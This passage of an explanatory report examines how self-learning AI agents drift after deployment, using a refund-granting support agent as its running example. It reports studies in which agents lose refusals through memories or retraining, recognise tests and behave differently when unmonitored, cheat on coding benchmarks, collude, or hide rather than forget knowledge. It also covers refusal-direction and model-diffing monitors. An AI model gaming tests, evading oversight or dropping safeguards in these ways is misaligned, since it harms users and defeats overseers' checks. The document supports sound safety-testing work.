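In the hypothetical test, the agent still granted 10% of the refunds when it had no notes. Suppose the originally released version had granted only 4%. With 50 tickets, that gap could be due to chance, but if a larger test confirms it, the cause must be in the weights.

Changes in the weights are hard to read directly, so model diffing usually compares the two versions' activations while both read the same text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used a simple form of it. They gave both versions 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and calculated:

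δ_j = average of (h_new,j − h_old,j)

Here h denotes the activations in the model's middle layer at token j, and the average is over all the samples. They computed δ for each of the first five tokens. It usually revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text had nothing to do with that subject.

They first inserted δ into a prompt that makes the model turn an activation into words. For a model that had learned a preference for cats, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They also added a multiple of δ to the new version's activations while it answered unrelated requests, a technique called steering. A model trained on risky financial advice, when steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, wrote about high-growth stocks.

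The researchers tested 33 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Some had learned false facts, and others gave bad advice or hid a secret word. An AI investigator that saw these results and could send five prompts to both versions identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. An investigator without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Both did worse on the details, where the first scored at least 4 out of 5 on 30% of the models and the second on 1%.

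The cat-loving model had learned its preference from lists of numbers, through subliminal learning, and the investigator identified the preference without prompting the model. This was only one model, but the result suggests that diffing can find a trait that no filter on the training data would catch.

Minder and colleagues also warn that such models may be unusually easy to read. The examples in a narrow training set share a subject, and the model seems to overfit by representing that subject all the time. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations along δ with the corresponding part from the old version, the models did worse on their training material. Two of the three models tested did better on ordinary text, as expected if the trace came from overfitting. Mixing ordinary text into the training material made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of the two, no investigator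 reached an average grade above 2, although some models also learned the false facts less well. Broad training for chat left few or no traces.

The supplier's monthly retraining falls somewhere between these cases. Its tickets are all about customer support, so the method might reveal topics such as "electronics" and "refunds", which the supplier already knows. It would be less likely to reveal that the agent has become too generous. Mixing in old examples to prevent forgetting would probably make the new lesson even harder to detect.

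It may matter less which old version is used for the comparison. Minder and colleagues compared some models with a version from before chat training. This made the total change much larger, but the investigator did about as well. The supplier could therefore compare this month's agent with the original release. But the narrow training came last in that experiment, so a lesson the agent learned in March might be harder to find in December, after further training.

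### Crosscoders and persona vectors

An average difference merges everything the update changed into one direction. A crosscoder tries to separate the changes. It builds on the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe a model's activations as a sum of a few features chosen from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as apologies. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both versions of a model, but gives each feature a separate vector in each version. The lengths of those vectors show which version uses the feature more:

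R = |d_old| / (|d_old| + |d_new|)

If a feature's vector has length 0.2 in the old version and 1.8 in the new one, R is 0.1, so the feature belongs almost entirely to the new version. An R of 0.5 means both versions use the feature equally.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss small changes because they can use only a few features at a time and score better by describing what the two versions share. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) reserved 80% of the crosscoder's features for differences and trained it to predict them. In all ten test models, they found features that changed the model's behaviour when strengthened or weakened. Older crosscoders found none with comparable effects.

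In a model trained on narrow bad advice, one of these features responded to manipulative role-play and risky investments. This fits the explanation by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI that bad advice strengthens a malicious character already present in the model. But the new method needed about 200 million tokens of training text and only matched the simpler one used by Minder and colleagues, so a supplier would probably try the simpler one first.

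A persona vector takes even less work if the supplier already knows which trait to look for. It is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as flattery. The supplier can find it by averaging the activations over answers that show the trait and subtracting the average over answers that don't, and can then measure how far each new version has moved in that direction. Minder and colleagues cite work in which Chen and colleagues used such representations to control a model's traits during fine-tuning. A persona vector for flattery would not reveal a change in a trait that nobody thought to measure, whereas a crosscoder might.

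### Following features through many updates

If an agent retrains every month, comparing only its first and last versions would not show when a change happened. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) extends the crosscoder to several checkpoints at once, so a researcher can see in which checkpoints a feature is strong. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) instead builds a separate dictionary for each checkpoint. It matches features between consecutive checkpoints by how similarly they respond to the same texts, then records which ones persist.

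A dictionary can go out of date as the model changes. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) studied how a small model's output layer developed during pre-training. A dictionary made for the final checkpoint failed on early ones, while a dictionary trained on checkpoints from the whole period worked throughout. Monthly retraining changes a model far less than pre-training does, but the supplier would still have to check now and then that the features it tracks describe the current agent.

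The most detailed study of features during continual learning is *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026). Masip, van de Ven and colleagues trained a small image model on five tasks in turn, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. They then used a crosscoder to follow the five most important features of each task. They distinguish two causes of forgetting. A feature can become harder to read because it fades or overlaps with others, or it can stay clear while later layers stop reading it correctly.

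The researchers tested which had happened by building a new final layer that read the old features as before. This restored accuracy on the first task but helped only slightly on the others, so fading seemed to be the main cause. The features of old tasks had remained active throughout, so someone who checked only for their presence would have concluded that the model remembered its tasks, even though its accuracy had dropped. Masip and colleagues call these results preliminary because the experiment was small.

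### Checking that refusal survives

The same difficulty affects a proposal for safety checks. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested that overseers of a learning model could check whether it still has the mechanisms that make it refuse harmful requests, as well as whether it refuses them. The Initiative claims three advantages. If researchers have found the fifty features behind refusal, overseers can check those instead of sampling a huge number of prompts. They could run the check on every batch of updates, whereas behavioural tests are expensive and so happen less often. The check might also give early warning, because a mechanism might decay before the model fails a test.

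The Initiative conceded that the tools for this didn't exist yet. Researchers now have some of them, at least for refusal. They average a model's activations over harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones, which gives a "refusal direction". *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures this direction again at every checkpoint. It records the direction's size and how far it has rotated since the start. It also removes the direction from the model's activations and calculates how much refusal falls:

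fall = 1 − (refusal rate without the direction / normal refusal rate)

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, but only 9% once researchers remove the direction. That is a relative fall of 0.9, so refusal depends heavily on the direction. If an updated version still refuses 90% normally but 63% without the direction, the relative fall is only 0.3. The updated model refuses as often as before, but mostly through some other mechanism, so monitoring only the direction would be much less informative about refusal.

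The refusal direction also moves during ordinary training. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that it rotated in all three models studied, most in the early stages. The proposed check on every batch could detect this quickly, but if the direction rotates in nearly every update, an alarm based on rotation would go off constantly. The study suggests that rotation may contribute to the loss of safety, but does not show that it predicts the loss in time to prevent it.

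A more basic objection is that a mechanism can survive but stop doing its job. Later layers may stop using it, as can happen to features in the framework of Masip and colleagues. Harmful requests may also stop triggering it. *RefusalGuard* (2026) distinguishes this from damage to the mechanism, and tests whether fine-tuning has moved a model's activations for harmful requests away from the region that leads to refusal. A model can also learn an exception. The models that answered harmful requests in a cipher behaved normally in plain text, so a plain-text check might well have found nothing wrong.

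These failures weaken the efficiency claim. Fifty features are quick to check, but an overseer also has to check what activates them, what uses them and whether anything bypasses them. The mechanism check is therefore best used to supplement behavioural tests. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library, combines the two for any checkpoint. It also warns against treating a higher refusal rate as proof of safety, since a model that refuses everything would score well.

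Declining an unjustified refund isn't the same as refusing to help with a crime, so the electronics shop would have to find the mechanism its own agent uses to decline refunds. The supplier could compare the agent's activations on tickets where it rightly declined a refund with those on tickets where it rightly granted one, and take the difference as a direction. If removing that direction makes the agent grant far more refunds, the direction is worth checking after each retraining.

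### Whether single neurons make comparison easier

Most of these methods look for directions or features because researchers long believed that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that this belief was largely mistaken. It estimates that in one open model, Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. The exact share depends on how one counts weak activations and defines a single job, and Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

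If he is right, the supplier could compare neurons directly across two versions, without training a dictionary or matching up features, because each neuron keeps its place in the network during retraining. Work by his colleagues suggests that the neurons' labels would be informative. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Using only a neuron's description, a judge could tell passages the neuron responds to from random text with 95% accuracy. They also found that some neurons do mix concepts.

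*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron adds "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, two subjects that seem unrelated until one sees the word they share. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

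*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. It also reports that fine-tuning reuses what neurons already did, so descriptions written for the released version should remain useful to a supplier after retraining. In another experiment, most of the methods tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed to hide it instead. A supplier that tries to train a bad habit out of its agent could use this sort of comparison to check whether the habit is gone or only hidden.

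Critics doubt that the wider problem has become much easier. In *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Model size is also a practical obstacle. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons each of 23 open models needs on a token to predict almost as well as usual. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

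The neuron findings probably make before-and-after comparison easier, mainly by giving the supplier fixed units with readable labels. But the supplier still has to work out what thousands of small changes add up to. If neurons for "refund", "apology" and "customer is upset" all become slightly more active, the agent may have become too generous, or it may just have seen more complaints. Researchers also trained in the second post's hidden behaviours on purpose, so the warning from Minder and colleagues may apply to them as well.

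### When inspection and self-report disagree

On AuditBench, the introspection adapter that Shenoy and colleagues trained helped an investigator more than the best tool for examining a model's internals. Examining internals is still worth adding because it doesn't depend on what the agent is inclined to say, and this advantage is growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He considers this a reason to examine activations more closely, since outputs and written reasoning may reveal less.

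The two methods are not fully independent, because an introspection adapter works on the same activations that model diffing compares. Both could therefore miss a change that barely affects those activations. If neither finds a change, the supplier has weaker evidence that nothing changed than it would have from two unrelated tests.

When the agent's account of its behavior disagrees with what an inspection finds, the supplier can use the disagreement to choose the next test. Suppose the agent says it follows the refund policy, but deleting the refund note from its memory cuts unjustified refunds from 31% to 12%. The manager should believe the deletion test, because it measures what the agent does. A feature in the weights is weaker evidence. If a crosscoder finds a stronger "refund" feature and the agent reports nothing unusual, the supplier can weaken that feature and rerun the tickets.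 A fall in unjustified refunds would show that the agent relies on the feature. Strengthening it would show less, because strengthening almost any refund-related direction enough might produce refunds.

The agent may instead report a habit that inspection doesn't find. Introspection adapters often report faults that don't exist, and diffing often misses what an agent learned from mixed data, so neither result establishes whether the agent has the habit. The supplier can disregard both and test the old and new versions on the same tickets.

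## Testing whether safeguards have weakened

Comparing two versions on the same tickets works for refunds because the shop already suspects a problem there. Safeguards need separate tests, since an agent can get better at its job while becoming more willing to do harm. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that evidence of an agent's capability doesn't show that it is safe. The electronics shop's agent could handle more tickets correctly every month and still, by December, give another customer's address to anyone who sounds worried enough. The supplier tested for that before release, but the agent has changed since then.

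### Why a passed test goes out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative pointed out in January 2026 that a safety institute's report describes the model it tested, but users get a long series of other models if the weights change in use. The safeguards can also change, because training stores them in the same weights as the model's abilities and nothing protects them from an update meant to improve the model's coding.

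The Initiative imagines CodeBot, a coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them, so the original measurement of its abilities is out of date. It also starts refusing less often, because people who object to a refusal usually turn out to be legitimate. It may also learn to recognize tests, since testers tend to write formally and probe systematically. If CodeBot becomes more careful only with messages like that, it will keep passing its safety tests while being less careful with ordinary users.

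Recognising tests is the worst of these for an overseer, because it undermines the tests that would detect the other two. It also has the least evidence. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) summarises an earlier experiment that compared how models handled harmful requests in a monitored evaluation and in unmonitored deployment. Most models showed no worrying difference, but some advanced reasoning models were moderately deceptive. The experiment didn't test whether a model can learn from its users to recognise tests.

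The Initiative was writing about weights, but experiments on agents suggest that memory deserves as much attention.

### What happened to agents that improved themselves

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents before and after the agents improved themselves. They use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to unintended harm. They studied changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows to produce an answer). Three of their experiments used the same 160 requests to write malware. The last column of the table shows scores on three different programming tests.

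| What changed | Model | Malware requests refused | Score on programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 31.3% → 0.6% | 19.9% → 31.7% |
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4% → 54.4% | 46% → 60% |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | 36.3% → 5.6% | 81.6% → 93.3% |

The first model trained itself by inventing and solving harmless coding problems. Its share of safe answers on a broader set of 400 harmful requests fell from 70.5% to 63.5%, and tests every ten training steps showed a gradual decline. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the original model on the correct solutions, without rewards, the share fell further, to 52.25%. But this was a small model that had refused only a third of malware requests before this training, so a commercial agent's safeguards might weaken less.

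The memory result is more worrying because that model started with strong safeguards. It worked on 50 software problems over three rounds and wrote down strategies. With these in its context window, its rate of harmful compliance rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In another quarter of cases, it neither refused nor produced malware that counted as a success. The comparison is flawed, though, because the instructions also changed. Without the strategies, they only called the model a helpful coding assistant. With the strategies, they also told it to use its past successes to complete the task, which may account for some of the difference.

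In the workflow experiment, software revised the workflow's steps over 20 rounds to raise its programming score. The winning workflow writes three answers and picks one, which looks harmless. In one example, two of the three programs only simulated contacting an attacker's server, and the workflow picked the one that really contacted it.

In the tool experiments, one agent built a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then reused it on medical records, where ages and postcodes could still identify patients. Across eight models, agents handled such tasks unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. When the researchers offered agents software projects with hidden malicious code, the best model refused only 7.28% of them. These results don't show that learning weakened a safeguard, because the study didn't compare the agents with ones that save no tools. In their later version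 of the tests, Liu and colleagues report a rate of zero before agents started to save tools, but the rate had to be zero because those agents had no saved tools to misuse.

### A sudden change in customer service

One of the memory experiments closely resembles the electronics shop. One model played customers, an agent answered them, and another model's ratings went into the agent's memory. Every ten rounds, Shao and colleagues gave the agent ten test requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

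A shop that tested its agent at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. But this was one run of 100 rounds with ten test requests, so we can't tell from it how common such jumps are. The basis for the rater's scores is also unclear, because the rater instructions printed in the paper are for a sales test in which a seller gets a high score only by lying about a drone.

For a larger comparison, the researchers wrote the memories by hand. They made 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with six past conversations and a success rate for every action the agent could take. In one service case, the memory listed a 99.5% success rate for refunds and 2% for explaining the policy. When a customer asked, "What is your exchange policy?", Gemini 2.5 Pro issued a full refund. In a medical case, a user reported being shot in the chest, and the same model recommended rest and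 deep breathing because its memory showed that people disliked being sent to hospital.

The seven models behaved unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average. None of them behaved unsafely without memory, so the memories caused the failures.

### Whether hand-written memories exaggerate the effect

In February 2026, Liu and colleagues repeated the 40 cases with 11 newer models. The two teams share several members, so this is not an independent replication. With the memories, ten of the models behaved unsafely in 90–100% of the customer service cases. Without them, only one model behaved unsafely, in a single case. The sales cases are weaker evidence, because ten of the models behaved unsafely in 40–80% of them even without memories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not behave unsafely in any of the cases.

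The hand-written memories probably exaggerate the effect. They came with instructions that defined success as a satisfaction score of 90 or higher, and with statistics far more lopsided than a real shop's. In one past conversation, the agent refunded a customer who had only asked about the returns policy, so Gemini could copy that response. A real notes file would be messier and include many conversations that ended well without a refund.

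Memories that agents build up themselves have a smaller but consistent effect. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on harmful web tasks after they had gathered experience from harmless ones. The share of harmful requests they carried out rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, with GPT-4o going from 37% to 50%. In another experiment, which retested agents every 20 steps, harmful compliance rose early and never returned to its starting level.

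They also ran the control that the malware experiment lacked, replacing the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was 38% with the instructions and 51% with the memories, so the content of the memories mattered more than their length. The memories described how to get things done and rarely when to stop. Retrieving more of them made the agent less safe, even though each was harmless.

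Some of the rise comes more from greater skill than from weaker refusal. In about 39% of the household cases where memory turned Claude Sonnet 4.5 from safe to unsafe, memory mainly helped the model format its output correctly, which let it complete a task it had previously failed. A tester should therefore record refusals separately from completed harmful tasks, because an agent that always tried to comply but used to fail has become more capable without losing a safeguard.

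Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed perfectly in the hand-written cases, but its harmful compliance on the web tasks rose from 17% to 23%. Passing a test with artificial memories is therefore weak evidence that a model will be safe with its own memories.

The best evidence on newer models comes from *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, November 2026). In scripted conversations about minor coding chores, users told an agent to stop asking for confirmation, and the agent wrote its own notes. In a later session, it faced simulated high-stakes tasks, such as a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. Without the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions less than 1% of the time. With them, Sonnet did so in 66–81% of trials and Opus in 35–58%, depending on the type of task. The notes usually had a larger effect than the full record of the original conversation,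 because the agent tended to write down a single request as a standing rule.

In another experiment, agents corrected outdated software tests. Their notes from this legitimate work raised Opus 4.8's rate of cheating on a coding benchmark from 29% to 74%. Fable 5 was barely affected, but it was vulnerable to a different harmful effect of memory. After a user complained that feedback was too gentle, Fable 5's notes led it to report flaws in 54% of sound arguments, up from at most 4%.

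These notes are more realistic than ones researchers wrote, though the conversations were still scripted. Liang and colleagues also rated how far each note went beyond what the user had said, but the ratings didn't consistently predict unsafe behaviour, so a manager who reads the notes still has to test the agent with them.

Learning can also leave safeguards intact or strengthen them. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite their own core instructions. The researchers gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models and tried 30 attacks with hidden commands. All four models resisted the attacks at least slightly better than before, and for one of them the success rate of attacks fell from 53% to 33%. Many popular posts on the site were about security, which probably explains the improvement.

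### What repeated testing costs

Suppose an agent fails a safety test with probability p. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep the chance of missing the problem to 5%, a tester sets this to 0.05, which for small p gives:

n ≈ −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

If n trials produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 47,000 in total to reach the same conclusion. This standard is reasonable for a shop with 10,000 tickets a week, because a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about one failure a week.

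Running 30,000 trials on each version would take 144,000 trials a day at Cursor's pace of one new version every five hours. Assuming, for illustration, that a trial costs 10 cents, testing would cost $14,400 a day, or more than $5 million a year. A supplier that retrains monthly would pay $36,000 a year. But if 500 shops each have private notes, one round of testing would take 15 million trials, because each shop would need its own 30,000.

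Large declines take far fewer trials to detect. When the coding agent's refusal rate had fallen to 54.4%, the chance that it would refuse ten malware requests in a row was about 0.2%, so ten requests would almost certainly have revealed the change. A supplier could run 300 trials on every version, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, and run the full 30,000 less often. The short test would usually miss smaller faults, with only about a 26% chance of showing any failure if the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. Forecasts of how an agent will change might help the supplier decide which versions need the full test.

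The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Thirty thousand rewordings of a hundred questions provide much less evidence than thirty thousand different questions. The result applies only to the kinds of request in the test, so a test on ordinary tickets shows little about how the agent handles a determined fraudster.

Someone also has to judge the replies. Shao and colleagues compared a model's verdicts with a person's and found at most two disagreements in 40 for each agent. That is accurate enough to detect a failure rate of 70%, but not one of 1 in 10,000. A judge that wrongly flags one safe reply in a thousand would raise about 30 false alarms in 30,000 trials, few enough for staff to read. Missed failures are a bigger problem, because a judge that overlooks half of them doubles the number of trials needed.

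### Keeping the tests valid

Testing a learning agent can change it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that if an agent learns from its evaluations, it may learn to pass them without becoming any safer. The supplier should therefore test a copy that can't save notes or update its weights, then delete the copy. It should also keep the test conversations out of the next month's training data.

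Even if the agent never learns from a test, the supplier can make the test less reliable by using it to choose which version to release. A version that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials of a test. If the supplier tries up to 20 such versions and releases the first one that passes, there is about a 63% chance that it will release one of them. The supplier should run a final test on questions it hasn't used to choose or improve any version. Some of these should involve new situations, since a familiar trick in new wording may be too easy.

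The copy also needs the memory that the agent uses at work, loaded in the same way. Testing the agent with an empty notes file would measure the safeguards of the original release. If the agent fails, the supplier can repeat the test without the notes to find out whether the notes caused the failure. *MemEvoBench* (2026), which tests agents with misleading memories, found that harmful compliance dropped substantially without them, and it found a similar pattern in a more realistic memory system.

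Tests need harmless requests too, to catch an agent that simply refuses more requests of every kind. *Membrane* (2026) pairs each harmful request with a harmless one that looks similar. The shop could pair a stranger asking for a customer's address with a customer asking which address their own parcel went to. If the refusal rates for both kinds of request rise together, the agent hasn't become better at telling them apart.

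The supplier can make tests harder for the agent to recognise by writing requests in the style of real tickets and spreading them across ordinary conversations. Staff can also check a sample of real conversations for the same faults. If the agent does much worse there than in the tests, the test results aren't a reliable guide to how it treats customers.

### Attempts to restore safeguards

Reminders are the easiest remedy to apply. Shao and colleagues told the coding agent that its memories were for reference only and that it had to decide for itself. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%, while its programming score stayed the same. Across the hand-written cases, a reminder reduced unsafe behaviour from 71.8% to 51.4%.

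Reminders worked less reliably in the 2026 replication. A reminder cut GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe behaviour in sales from 100% to zero but left it at 100% in customer service. Two other models got worse in sales when reminded. For hidden malicious code, an explicit warning helped some models a lot. It cut Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate from 95% to 3% but hardly changed Kimi K2's.

Extra safety training had only a modest effect on a model whose weights had changed. Shao and colleagues trained one self-taught model on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers, which raised its share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the 64% it started with.

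An agent can also store examples of its own refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that this made the agent comply with harmful requests less often, but also made it refuse harmless ones. At the shop, notes about suspicious requests might protect customers' addresses but make it harder for honest customers to change their own.

### Safeguards that learn

If an agent keeps changing, fixed safeguards may no longer suit it. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) lets the safeguards learn while the agent's main model stays frozen. After every task, the system revises its written safety rules, memories, procedures and permissions. Less often, it retrains a guard, a small separate model that judges whether each risky step is safe.

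The researchers ran the system on 1,024 tasks in sequence, so it could use only what it had learned from earlier ones. The share of tasks that ended unsafely was 28.4% with the safeguards held fixed, 18.0% when only the written part learned, and 14.0% when the guard learned too. The agent completed 76.1% of its tasks, up from 43.8%, so the system wasn't simply blocking more. On 300 new tasks with learning switched off, 7.7% ended unsafely, compared with 29.2% for the best rival system that learns.

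These are large improvements, and most came from the written part, which people can read. But 7.7% is about 23 failures in 300 tasks, far above 1 in 10,000. The guard also became slightly worse at recognising safe cases. On one outside benchmark, it correctly passed 88.35% of them, down from 89.58%.

The guard's training includes a limit on drift:

L = L_verdict + β × D(new guard, original guard)

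L_verdict is the part of the loss that rewards correct verdicts, with a heavier penalty for calling something safe when it is unsafe. D measures how far the guard's verdicts have moved from the original's, and β sets how much D counts in the loss. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had proposed something similar for deployed models, with automatic retesting once they drift too far. *SafeCoEvo* limits the average change over the guard's training cases, so the guard's verdicts could still change sharply on a rare kind of request.

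A safeguard that learns can learn the wrong thing, so it needs the same repeated tests as the agent. The benchmarks Cheng and colleagues used gave a safety result after each task, which the shop wouldn't have. A customer whose address the agent gave away may never find out, and a guard that learned only from complaints would then treat that conversation as safe and become more likely to allow the next one.

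The supplier could keep the original guard running beside the one that learns, and have staff read the conversations that only the original flags. It could also place a few limits outside the parts of the system that updates can change. For example, if the software that looks up orders never shows the agent another customer's address, the agent can't reveal it, whatever the agent and its guard have learned.

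## Predicting how further learning will change the agent

Even a fresh test result doesn't show how an agent will change as it keeps learning. Suppose the electronics shop and the flower shop test their support agents on the same day, and both agents grant 5% of unjustified refund requests. The flower shop's notes are mostly about delivery times, while the electronics shop's notes include several lines about star ratings, which have had little effect so far. The electronics shop's agent therefore seems more likely to be too generous by spring.

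Stephanie Chan made a similar point in lectures at Harvard and Stanford in February 2026, which updated her keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* Standard safety tests and reward-based alignment training assume a static model, and they also take too many resources to repeat continually. She suggests that tests may hold up better if they check that behaviour stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws equally by day and by night, even if the laws change. The shop could check that its agent treats a refund request the same way whether or not the customer mentions a rating, whatever the refund policy is that month. Chan doesn't think such tests are enough, and they still cover only the present agent.

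### Simulating months of use

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing the path an agent may take as it learns, which they call its behavioural trajectory. They want to know which abilities and tendencies an agent could develop, how likely each one is, and how a particular deployed copy is likely to change. Testers would run copies of the agent through long simulated use, pause the learning at intervals to measure these abilities and tendencies, and train a predictor on the results.

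For the support agent, with invented numbers, the supplier could do this in four steps:

1. It makes 40 copies of the agent and gives each one 12 weeks of simulated work, at 1,000 tickets a week. Another model plays the customers, who react to the agent's replies and leave ratings. Some runs include a charger recall or a group of customers who coordinate to demand refunds.
2. Each copy learns as it would in real use, by writing notes every day and retraining every month.
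3. At the start and after every week, the supplier pauses the learning and gives each copy 300 test tickets.
4. It trains a predictor that takes in the agent's current state and the tickets expected over the next four weeks. The predictor estimates the chance that the agent will then grant more than 15% of unjustified refunds.

Each run provides nine four-week forecasts to learn from, so there are 360 in total. They come from only 40 separate runs, so the supplier should keep perhaps ten whole runs aside to check the predictor. If the predictor gives a 20% chance of trouble in 50 cases from those ten runs, about ten of the 50 should go wrong. The simulated work costs $48,000 at 10 cents a ticket, and the tests cost $15,600. That is a little less than the cost of two years of the full monthly safety tests.

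The predictor doesn't have to explain why the agent changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an early example by Bigelow and colleagues, a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up in its context window. Forecasting months of learning is much harder, partly because the agent's behaviour affects which customers write in next. An agent might also behave differently if it recognises that it is in a simulation.

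### Small differences that grow

Pacchiardi and colleagues name two obstacles that could defeat such forecasts. One is sensitivity to small differences, the reason nobody can forecast the weather months ahead. Suppose two copies of the support agent differ slightly in how often they grant unjustified refunds, and the gap doubles every week:

gap after t weeks = starting gap × 2ᵗ

If one copy starts at 5.0% and the other at 5.1%, and the gap doubles every week, it reaches 1.6 points after four weeks and 12.8 points after seven. Measuring the starting rates ten times as precisely would take a hundred times as many trials, but would extend a useful forecast by only about 3.3 weeks. If the gap halved every week instead, the two copies would soon be almost identical and forecasting would be easy.

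Nobody seems to have measured such a doubling time in an agent with lasting memory, but there is good evidence that chance matters. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents work through hundreds of tasks on websites and save written lessons. They ran each set-up three times without changing anything. In 17 of 24 comparisons, results varied more between runs with memory than between runs without it. On one set of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 points with one of the two memory methods.

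The order of the tasks mattered too, and a shop can't control the order in which its customers write in. In the usual order, which starts with easier tasks, that method raised the success rate by 1.5 points, a gain that could be chance. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, it lowered the rate by 4.5 points.

These results suggest that a supplier shouldn't rely on one simulated run, or on tickets in one convenient order. They don't establish that small differences grow exponentially, and three runs give only a rough idea of the spread.

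Song and Cai (2026), in *World Model Science*, provide some evidence against the worst case. At each step of a task, they compared what agents seemed to believe with the task's true state. Errors tended to follow other errors, but their growth was bounded, and in simulated household tasks the agents could recover from wrong beliefs. However, these were single tasks of limited length, which restricts how far an error can spread, and the agents kept nothing afterwards. An agent that saves a wrong belief in its notes may find it harder to recover.

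### More than one place to end up

The other obstacle is that an agent may have several stable end states, known as attractors, and testers may find only some of them. Suppose the support agent's rate of unjustified refunds follows a simple rule. Below 20%, it moves halfway towards 5% each week, because managers correct the occasional mistake. Above 20%, it moves halfway towards 60% each week, because customers hear about the refunds and more of them reward the agent for giving them. A copy that starts at 18% falls to about 6% in four weeks, while one that starts at 22% rises to about 58%.

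If every simulated run stays below 20%, the supplier will see only the harmless end state, but a charger recall could still push a real agent past the threshold. Simulation can also miss rare paths by chance. If one copy in a hundred ends up at 60%, there is a 67% chance that none of the 40 simulated copies will, but about five of the supplier's 500 shops would have such an agent. Simulated runs can therefore show that a bad end state exists but can't rule one out.

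Ye and colleagues found a habit that reinforced itself. When a map website failed to load, an agent estimated distances with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a globe. This sometimes produced an accepted answer, so the agent saved the trick. The earlier the agent saved it, the more often it used the trick in later tasks.

Groups of agents can reinforce a habit too. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had eight agents repeatedly choose whether to collude. The agents could see everyone's past choices and results. Colluders gained 20% if enough agents joined them and lost 20% if too few did. When success took two or four colluders, early successes drew in more agents. When it took six or eight, early failures often brought collusion close to zero by the third round. In one run that needed four, the number of colluders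 rose from five to seven to all eight, although the researchers had trained the agents not to collude. Most of the contrast is between games with different thresholds, so this is only partial evidence that the same system can settle into either of two end states.

*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) gives a clearer case. Twenty copies of Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose among 16 positions, with a reward that peaked at one position and a bonus at another. The agents gathered together in all 72 runs of the main experiment. When the reward and the bonus were about equally attractive, runs with identical settings ended in different places depending on the random seed. Qian concludes that a change in incentives tends either to switch the group to another end state or to do nothing. If the support agent works similarly, giving star ratings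 slightly less weight might have no effect.

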